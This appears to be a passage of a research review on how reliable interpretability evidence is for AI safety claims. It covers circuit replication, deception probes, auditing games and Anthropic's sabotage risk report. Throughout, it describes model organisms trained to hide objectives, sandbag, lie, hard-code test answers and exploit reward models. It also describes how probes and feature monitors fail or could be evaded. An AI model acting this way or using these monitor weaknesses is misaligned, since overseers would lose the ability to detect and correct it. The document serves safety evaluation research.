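They found that seemingly minor changes in these choices can greatly alter the score. For example, Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads, which leaves many connections outside the circuit intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that a similar shortcut in other models raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An assessor can therefore learn little about P from a faithfulness score without knowing exactly how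 the researchers calculated it.

### One behavior, analyzed 15,840 ways

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much such choices affect the conclusion a company would report. Mahale imagines two competent analysts who examine GPT-2 small with the same software but choose different, equally defensible settings. The task is again indirect object identification.

Mahale tried every combination of options for seven choices, including the search method, the way of disabling parts, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the rule for choosing a circuit's size.

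The other 7,561 analyses each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement lists the layers that contribute most and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The program produced nine different statements. The most common, from 41.1% of the analyses, describes a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers at 28.5%.

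| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Any two analyses | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Randomly chosen circuits of the same size, layers only | 38.2% |

Circuits found by analysis agree with each other more often than random circuits of the same size, so they contain some information about the model. But no single rule about method would make analysts agree. Standardizing the measure of success helped most, and more than half of the pairs still disagreed.

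Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file an interpretability claim only if enough defensible analyses lead to the same statement. If π* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and α is the tolerated disagreement, a claim is "filable" when

π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale tested three tolerances, which required π* to be at least 95%, 90% or 80%. It was 41.1%, and still just 72.9% in a version with only two possible statements.

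This criterion measures only whether analyses agree, so a method that returned "early layers" for every model would pass easily even if that answer were wrong. Disagreement still limits how many analyses can be correct. If exactly one of the nine statements is right, at most 41.1% of the analyses found it. An assessor who knows only that the analyst picked some defensible method, and who weights all the combinations equally, should therefore give the analyst's statement at most a 41.1% chance of being correct.

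The study's weakest point is the range of circuit sizes it compares. About a third of the statements come from circuits with 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the sentences right, which is no better than guessing between the two names. An assessor could reasonably reject those circuits before comparing their statements. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always gave the same statement, but so do random circuits of that size. If we drop both extremes and recalculate from Mahale's figures for each size, statements from equal-sized circuits still differ in about 46% of pairs.

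The study covers one model and one task, so the rate could be quite different for other models or tasks. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August.

### Why several explanations can fit

Analysts might disagree because some of them are wrong, or because the evidence fits more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, examined the second possibility in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to allow a complete list of candidate explanations. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, several circuits could reproduce a network's output without error, each circuit had several valid interpretations, and a network could match several algorithms. The number of valid explanations grew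 dramatically with network size.

When several explanations fit the same evidence, how much this matters for a safety claim depends on what each one implies. Suppose ten explanations of the assistant fit equally well and the assessor has no reason to prefer any of them, so each has a 10% chance of being right. If nine of the ten imply that the assistant never discloses another customer's data, the assessor can be 90% confident that it doesn't, without knowing which explanation is correct.

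Circuits also vary because researchers estimate them from samples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a connection's importance is an average over many prompts, and that its effect differs greatly from one prompt to the next. A search method ranks connections by their estimated averages and keeps the highest, so small errors can change which ones it keeps.

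For example, suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.12 and 0.10, and each varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the weaker connection will appear stronger about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,400 prompts. A circuit may involve hundreds of such comparisons.

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable circuits are on three tasks and three models, the largest with a billion parameters. They resampled the prompts, reworded them and changed the settings of the circuit search. The faster approximations that most researchers use added further noise, and the resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely rerun the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuit varies.

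### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. Their training starts from random values, and an autoencoder that finds the concepts a model uses should learn the same features from a different starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same data from the same model. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different random starting values.

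The same effect appeared in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. An older design was more stable than the newer one that many researchers prefer. More data may not fix the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder's functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. If turning up "this record belongs to someone else" reliably stops the assistant from disclosing the record, the feature still has a real effect, even if another seed would have divided the activations differently. But failing to find a feature for a dangerous concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since another seed might produce one.

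A more basic check is to apply an interpretability tool to an untrained network. Researchers often score features automatically by having a language model describe each one and measuring how well the description predicts when the feature is active. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), these scores fail to separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A high score alone therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Simple patterns in the text could produce readable features in either kind of network.

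### What has recurred

Other retests have gone better. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks trained on the same task learn the same parts (strong universality) or only follow the same general principles, with different details (weak universality). They found evidence only for the weak version, since the matrices that a network used varied from one training run to the next. A developer could therefore reuse the outline of an explanation after retraining a model, but would have to check the details again.

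Language models show a similar pattern. Tigges and colleagues, whose work *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews, followed the indirect object circuit through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost their roles, but the algorithm remained the same. Other teams found heads that continue sequences such as the months in several model families, and a subject–verb agreement circuit that is consistent across English and Spanish in one model. Some of the roles that Wang and colleagues described therefore exist well beyond GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also mentions that the original GPT-2 small circuit fails systematically on certain harmless inputs.

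The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are the most detailed evidence that a mechanism can stay the same even when the circuits found for it vary. The circuits differed between common and rare words, and also between repeated searches that used new words of the same rarity, but neither difference affected the computation. A smaller set of circuits for subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

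To check that the method didn't always report "the same computation", the team also trained six small networks to follow one of two different rules, depending on a cue. The method correctly reported different mechanisms in those networks. On the main task, it could have missed differences in accuracy of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a mechanism, but very coarse compared with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

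These results seem to contradict Mahale, who rejected the possibility that the circuits were interchangeable. Any two of Mahale's circuits got about the same share of sentences right, but the sentences they got right overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. The conflict may come mainly from the search methods. The 75 circuits all came from one slow method, which in the larger models recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. The team had avoided faster methods like Mahale's because one of them recovered only 2% to 15% at the same circuit size. If that explains the conflict, P should depend heavily on whether the explanation comes from a circuit that can do the task.

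### Certified circuits

Some of the instability can also be removed by design. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples. They keep a part of the network only if almost every run includes it, and leave out any part on which the runs disagree. They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that their decision to include or exclude each remaining part would be the same if somebody added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples. If each run deletes a given example with probability *p*, and a decision requires agreement in more than a share τ of the runs, then

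*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

In their main image experiments, *p* is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, so *r* is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to a single example. In other experiments *r* reached 59, but by the formula each run must then delete almost 99% of the examples, which is possible only with a large collection.

Certified circuits also performed better in practice. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections than the ordinary method needed. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, it was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit. When the team repeated the search on unusual images of the same objects, certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones. Finding a certified circuit took only about 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary search.

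The guarantee covers changes in the examples, but Mahale's results suggest that such changes are not the main source of disagreement. Fixing the sample of prompts lowered the share of differing statements by only 0.09 percentage points, while fixing the measure of success lowered it by almost 14. Two analysts who used different search methods could each certify a circuit and still report different mechanisms.

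A stable circuit may also describe the network badly. On one set of difficult photographs, the full image network was right 7% of the time. The certified circuits were right 94% of the time, though each was tested only on the kind of object it was built for. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, since the circuits seem to capture the concept without distracting details. For a safety claim it would be a defect, because an assessor needs an explanation that predicts when the network fails, and these circuits succeed on most of the images the network gets wrong.

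### From the record to a value of P

| Claim | Retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Group networks multiply matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Stander and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Right about single neurons; no evidence of multiplication |
| Group networks sort rearrangements into families (Stander and colleagues) | Wu and colleagues | Right about single neurons; guaranteed accuracy of 0% |
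| Group networks compare pairs of points (Wu and colleagues) | Their own proofs for 100 networks | Guarantee of at least 95% for 45 networks |
| 26 heads identify the indirect object (Wang and colleagues) | Their own tests, Miller and colleagues, later work on Pythia | Algorithm recurs in other models; circuit incomplete; score depends on method |
| Defensible analyses of that task lead to the same statement | Mahale | Statements differ in 73.2% of pairs |
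| Circuits that look different work differently | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Same computation in the tasks tested |
| Sparse autoencoders find a model's own features | Paulo and Belrose | 30% of features shared across seeds in one case |
| Certified circuits stay the same when examples change | Proof and new searches by Anani and colleagues | Proof covers small changes; circuits usually more stable on new data |

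Only the first two rows and the indirect object circuit concern a specific explanation that other researchers retested. None of these three explanations survived in full, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/5 that the next one will. If holding up only requires that retests confirm a substantial part of the explanation, all three did, and the rule gives 4/5.

If the assessor used these figures directly as P for the assistant, the difference between them would greatly change how much testing is required. The expected-value standard would require about 7,200 clean tests with P = 0.2 and about 850 with P = 0.8. The 95% standard would require about 43,300 and 15,600 respectively, compared with 30,000 for a company with no explanation. Even these requirements are too lenient, because they don't account for gaps in coverage.

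Neither meaning of "held up" is clearly right. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the field's standards are still evolving, and cite recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. For a safety claim, a more useful third meaning would be that the explanation correctly predicted that a failure would not occur, but none of these retests measured that.

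There are also only three cases, and two of them concern the same networks. They are not a random sample either. Researchers tend to retest explanations that are famous or that they doubt, and the ones they doubt are more likely to fail. But researchers rarely publish failed attempts to explain a network, so the published record may be too favorable, and nobody knows which of these two effects is larger.

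Explanations have probably held up better for these small networks than they would for an assistant like the company's. The group networks have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians had already solved, yet it took three teams to reach an explanation that fits about half of the networks. Stander and colleagues had access to every possible input and still found the work difficult, and they expected real models to be harder.

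## How well do readings of internals reveal unsafe behavior in large models?

Most of the explanations retested so far describe how a small network gets the right answer. A safety claim about a large model is more likely to concern deception or sabotage, and it is often an absence claim, meaning a claim that the model lacks some property. Researchers rarely try to explain the whole mechanism behind such a property. Instead, they read the model's internals for signs of it, for example with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. To learn how well these readings work, they need models known to have the property. Confirmed natural examples are scarce, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

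### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025 with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and to deny doing so. This hidden objective produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* mentions putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

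*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the auditing game found the model's objective. That count alone doesn't show whether the decisive clues came from the model's internals, its training data or conversation with it. No one can rerun the game with one tool removed, because the auditors now know the answer.

A second game went worse for the auditors. The planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and a single team examined ten models. According to Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Introspection Adapters*, ten detection methods, including prompting and probes, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked more promising after the game, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) treats these later results as weak evidence because the auditors already knew which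 models were sandbagging. It gives no detection rates because a single team can play only once without knowing the answers.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

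The agent could always talk to the model, and in each condition it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
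| Model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply that someone else has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Best tool for reading or steering activations | Yes | 44% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

(The three successful behavioral tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, they did no better than conversation alone.)

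Internal tools helped most where the flaw was easiest to find. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by almost four percentage points when such models had the stronger secrecy training. The hardest models were trained on conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. For these, no tool of any kind improved on talking to the model by more than 2.1 percentage points.

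The agent often failed to use informative readings. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with each of two behavioral tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger auditor might learn more from the same readings.

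Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models report their own flaws. Using hundreds of models with known planted behaviors, they trained an introspection adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe what it has learned. An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of audits on the same 56 models. They report 53% for the next-best method, but the table lists 58% for raw text, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one point.

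With the adapter, an open copy of the model from the 2025 game reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned its goal of scoring well with a reward model. An auditor would have learned that something was wrong without learning the cause. Models with the adapter also tend to report flaws that they don't have but that appear in the adapter's training set.

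### Probes for deception

A probe takes less work than an audit and scores every reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when the alarm threshold was set so that about 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* They found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. When they set the threshold using whole replies, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

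They then tested this probe and three other detectors in two new settings. In one, they told 31 open models to lie. In the other, they trained 13 model organisms to lie and kept only the responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief the model was hiding. For instance, one organism reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her sentence into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

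| Detector | Balanced accuracy when told to lie | When trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5.)

An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the team had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe also did no better than chance when the team instructed a model to hide the user's gender without training it to, so training wasn't the only problem. But on the trained liars, the probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest reply about 75% of the time. Its scores therefore contained some information about lying, and a threshold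 set on ordinary chat was probably wrong for these questions.

All four detectors worked better on instructed lies when the model was more capable, which gives some hope that they will work on larger models. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, though such detectors might be useful alongside other auditing tools.

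### When a false statement is a lie

These scores mean little if the test set mislabels other behavior as lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model says something to create a false belief.

A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could be doing so by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without representing what Alice will believe. When a model is role-playing, it is also unclear whether it means to deceive. When a benchmark cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, the model lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Gemini read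 that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Cooney and colleagues found the same weakness in the seven families of existing model organisms they surveyed, with little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Their remedy is circular, as they acknowledge, because researchers must be able to detect a lie before they can certify that an organism is lying. As a result, the lies that are hardest to detect never enter the test set.

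Even with correct labels, a detector trained on some examples of deception will recognize others only if they have something in common inside the model, as Smith and colleagues point out. In the extreme case of a model that is just a huge table of stored replies, the false replies would share no internal pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labeled examples, which should be an advantage when nobody knows what the flaw is. It should also help when labeled examples are few or unreliable, because it has already found the concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the second idea by comparing probes built on autoencoder features with simpler methods in four difficult conditions: little data, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

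The autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The team, which included Nanda, concluded that current autoencoders fall short but did not rule out other uses. Autoencoders also gave little benefit overall in the 56-model comparison.

### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's AI assistant has a hidden objective to pass customers' data to outsiders. The assessor asks the assistant whether it does, it says no, and a deception probe classifies its answer as honest. How much this should reassure the assessor depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that probe reading if the objective exists, divided by its probability if the objective doesn't exist.

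With the corrected detection rate of 73.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ratios are

alarm: 0.732 / 0.01 ≈ 73

clean reading: (1 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.27

By Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior odds, 1 to 9, by the likelihood ratio. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 89%, while a clean reading lowers it only to 2.9%. The probe is therefore much better at supporting a claim that a hidden objective is present than a claim that it is absent. At the original 96% detection rate, a clean reading would have lowered the probability to 0.4%.

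But researchers measured both detection rates on lies they had instructed the model to tell. Let *t* be the probability that the probe works equally well on a hidden objective that arose by itself. If it doesn't, suppose that it sounds the alarm 1% of the time whether or not the objective exists. With *d* as the detection rate, the ratio for a clean reading becomes

[*t*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *t*) × 0.99] / 0.99

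| Probability that the probe transfers (*t*) | Remaining doubt, 73.2% detection | Remaining doubt, 96% detection | Remaining doubt, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

When *t* is 50%, a perfect detector barely improves on the mediocre one, because a clean reading can at most halve the odds. Rewording the question and taking more readings doesn't remove this limit. If the assessor treats five clean readings as independent, the doubt falls to 0.02% when transfer is certain, but only to 5.3% when *t* is 50%.

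The models trained to lie give a rough idea of how badly a probe can transfer. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only 5% of lies. A clean reading would then lower the doubt from 10% to 9.6%.

This matters most for a model that behaves well only in tests, because clean tests wouldn't raise P, which may have to reach 0.9999. If P starts at 0.9, the reading alone would have to cut the odds of a flaw about 1,100-fold, so the assessor could allow at most about a 1 in 1,100 chance that the probe doesn't transfer.

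In practice, *t* has to account for more than the difference between planted and natural flaws. The probe must also measure the right concept and cover every route by which the flaw could operate. If an assessor gives a 90% chance that the probe measures the right concept, 80% that it covers every route, and 70% that its results transfer from planted to natural flaws, each assuming the ones before it, *t* is about 50%.

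### Measuring the right concept

A deception probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked eight earlier probes for this problem. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions either as themselves or as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

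For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes separated true from false answers fairly well, with a score of 0.86 where chance is 0.5. But every false answer followed a character prompt, and no true answer did. When the team placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the score fell to 0.44.

Another of their tests set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe rated two replies, a correct one in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The same probe scored 0.17, so it usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest. All but one of the other probes also did worse than chance, and that one often gave reversed results elsewhere.

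The team trained a new probe on data that included correct answers that disobeyed instructions. It scored 0.98 on the characters and got a perfect score on the obedience test. So the problem can be fixed once someone identifies it, but an assessor can check only for confusions that someone has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for such confusions but only 0.17 on the characters.

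Even a perfect lie detector might miss a bad goal. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has such a goal but lacks the information to report it. The model could then deny having the goal without lying.

### Covering every route

A reading also covers only the places where somebody looked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that shows how much this can leave out. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in ordinary words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

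A standard natural language autoencoder reads one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one on versions of Qwen3-8B that were keeping a word secret. For six of the words, the autoencoder revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, which it had been trained to read. The secret also appeared mostly in descriptions of the first tokens of a reply, so an auditor who sampled other tokens could easily miss it.

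Reading the activations at every token and layer takes too much work for long transcripts. If customers send the assistant a million requests a day, each involving 500 tokens, an auditor of a 36-layer model would have 18 billion places to look each day. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens instead. This made the secret word harder to find but made invented facts easier to detect, until the averaged span reached the length of the invented passage. The best number of tokens to average therefore depends on the flaw, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

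Giving the tool many layers at once helped, and a short final phase of training reduced the number of false statements in its descriptions. But longer training on reconstruction made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions kept improving. Details that matter to an auditor may contribute little to reconstructing an activation.

Sparse autoencoders learn features only from data in which those features are active, so they can miss a feature for carrying out a harmful plan, which should almost never be active in ordinary use. To capture it, researchers would have to provoke the model into harmful planning, and the same feature might not be active when the model plans harm unprovoked.

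### From planted flaws to natural ones

There is some direct evidence that success on planted flaws doesn't carry over to ordinary behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor had to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Three tools that read activations gave it no advantage over reading the transcript, although similar tools had clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly trained models. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings made no difference. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but included an explicit causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

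However, this experiment concerned the causes of everyday behavior, not hidden objectives. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, the tools failed because the question was unsuited to them, and they might do better at detecting a goal the model is actively pursuing.

Researchers also disagree about whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think they may be easier, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. The models in *Pando* (2026) follow a planted decision rule, such as when to buy a car, so researchers know exactly which facts a tool should point to. *Pando* uses the idea that planted flaws are easier to find to argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real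 audit.

But planting a flaw can damage the model in ways that hide the flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 of the Pando models and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The original models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their reasoning on mathematics problems no longer resembled that of the model they came from. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, a simple tool that translates activations into words also tended to recover the rule better. In a separate set of 19 small models, the same tool's success correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76). Some failures on model organisms may therefore be due to this damage, and the tools could do better on an intact model.

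Cooney and colleagues sketch what a convincing argument would require, for example to show that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself to outside computers. One team would train model organisms to evade the detector, and a second team would try to catch them. The detection rate would count only if the first team's efforts were at least as demanding as training a leading model, which costs far more than any such team can spend. The assessor would also have to rule out that a model makes its lies easy to detect during the contest and hides them better afterwards. Cooney and colleagues expect this to take several rounds of contests, and are unsure whether a fully satisfactory argument will ever be possible.

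## How have AI developers and regulators weighed evidence from model internals?

AI companies have had to decide for themselves how much weight to give evidence from model internals, because they keep releasing models while researchers argue over how far to trust it. In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic defined safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and said that the fourth might require methods nobody had yet worked out, such as showing mechanistically that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Evidence from internals has played a much smaller part in the company's risk reports since then.

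### A safety case built on features

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined possible safety arguments for a level-four model, which might be able to help with catastrophic attacks, replicate in the real world without human help, or do AI research on its own. Grosse presented the sketches, one of which relies on interpretability, as hypothetical examples, not company policy.

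Its central claim is that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without setting off a monitor that reads the model's features. Researchers would build the monitor by using sparse autoencoders, or a similar method, to find features for deception, malign planning and harmful intent. Medium-concern features, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts, since a model may lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. High-concern features, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active. If one were active more than a handful of times in use, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

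To show that the monitor works, researchers would suppress a feature in a model organism that misbehaves. If the misbehavior stops, the feature probably helps cause it. They would also hold a contest in which one team trains a model to misbehave undetected in a specific context and another team tries to detect it. They would then turn features up and down to see whether the model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test.

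Grosse wasn't proposing fewer tests. In all the sketches, Grosse assumes that the company still runs its ordinary evaluations on models of several sizes, fine-tunes the models to bring out their abilities, and reads transcripts of failed tasks to confirm that the model really tried. The internal evidence would help show whether those tests can be trusted, and would also cover live use.

Unlike an explanation in a report, the monitor could also lead someone to intervene, as a filter outside the company's assistant could. This brings it closer to Littlewood and Rushby's second channel. But it reads the activations of the model it guards, so a model that could control its own activations might defeat it. The sketch treats this ability as implausible, while acknowledging that nobody has a clear picture of how to justify that. In *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a LessWrong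 discussion of the post, one commenter suggests testing this directly by asking a model for a travel guide to San Francisco and telling it to keep its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible.

### Doubts about the monitor

Grosse says that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". For the interpretability sketch, Grosse acknowledges that features of high concern are hard to find and may also be active in harmless contexts, and that model organisms may not resemble models that become misaligned by accident.

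*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* considers how researchers might find a feature that is almost never active in ordinary use. They could learn it from the model before safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behavior that the model didn't write, and hope it carries over. They could tell the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse catastrophic actions even when instructed to take them. They could push it toward bad behavior by altering its activations, but it isn't clear how features learned that way would apply to the unaltered model. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to believe the features probably transfer, but would struggle to become highly confident.

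A reply in defense of the sketch agrees that this is an open problem. It suggests that the alarm could depend on a combination of features. For example, it might sound when the feature for harmful intent is active but the feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is not.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion also questions the central claim. Suppressing a feature can show that it contributed to sabotage in the models tested, but not that all sabotage requires it. Another combination of features might also cause sabotage, as might a mechanism that features describe badly. Another commenter would be at least 80% confident of catching any particular attempt if researchers found, without much tuning on the test cases, a single feature that was necessary for the bad behavior across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. The commenter thinks this would cut the risk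 more than fivefold, but doubts that anyone would find such a feature.

The sketch's evidence would also come from only three model organisms. Even if the monitor succeeds on all three, a commenter puts the chance that it fails completely in real use at roughly one in three. Laplace's rule gives one in five, and the formula for clean tests gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. To lower that bound to 5%, the monitor would have to succeed on all of 59 organisms, and the result would still apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

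False alarms are easier to measure beforehand, because harmless requests are plentiful, but they could still make the plan unworkable. Suppose the company applies the withdrawal rule to its assistant, and a high-concern feature activates by mistake in one in a million requests. At a million requests a day, the monitor would raise about one false alarm daily, and the company would have to withdraw a harmless assistant within a week or so.

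### The first report on a real model

In October 2025, Anthropic released its first full argument about a real model's misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call it a risk report and not a safety case because it describes the level of risk without arguing that the risk meets a preset limit. Anthropic (2025) based the report on three claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

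Anthropic did not use interpretability "in any significant way" to support the claim about goals, where it would seem most useful. The company relied on well over a dozen behavioral evaluations and red-teaming techniques, hundreds of hours of conversation with the models, and monitoring of real use. So internal evidence did not replace, add to, or explain the behavioral tests in this case.

According to the report, Anthropic would have worried more that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities, and would have hoped to rely more on evidence from the model's internals, if it had not already deployed models of similar design, training and scale. Experience with those earlier models therefore provided some of the assurance that a mechanistic explanation might otherwise have provided. Anthropic also expected interpretability to offer firmer assurance in future against models that deliberately undermine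 their evaluations.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted draft and agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists seven categories of public evidence, including capability evaluations, the alignment audit, behavior observed in use and similarity to previous models. None consists of readings of the model's internals.

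METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without putting it into words. The model might also have learned to recognize evaluations without visibly reasoning about them. Reading the activations would be an obvious way to look for either, if the tools were good enough. METR recommended harder capability tests, better records of incidents, tests of whether models can tell evaluation from deployment, and checks of the monitors against model organisms, but it didn't ask for interpretability work.

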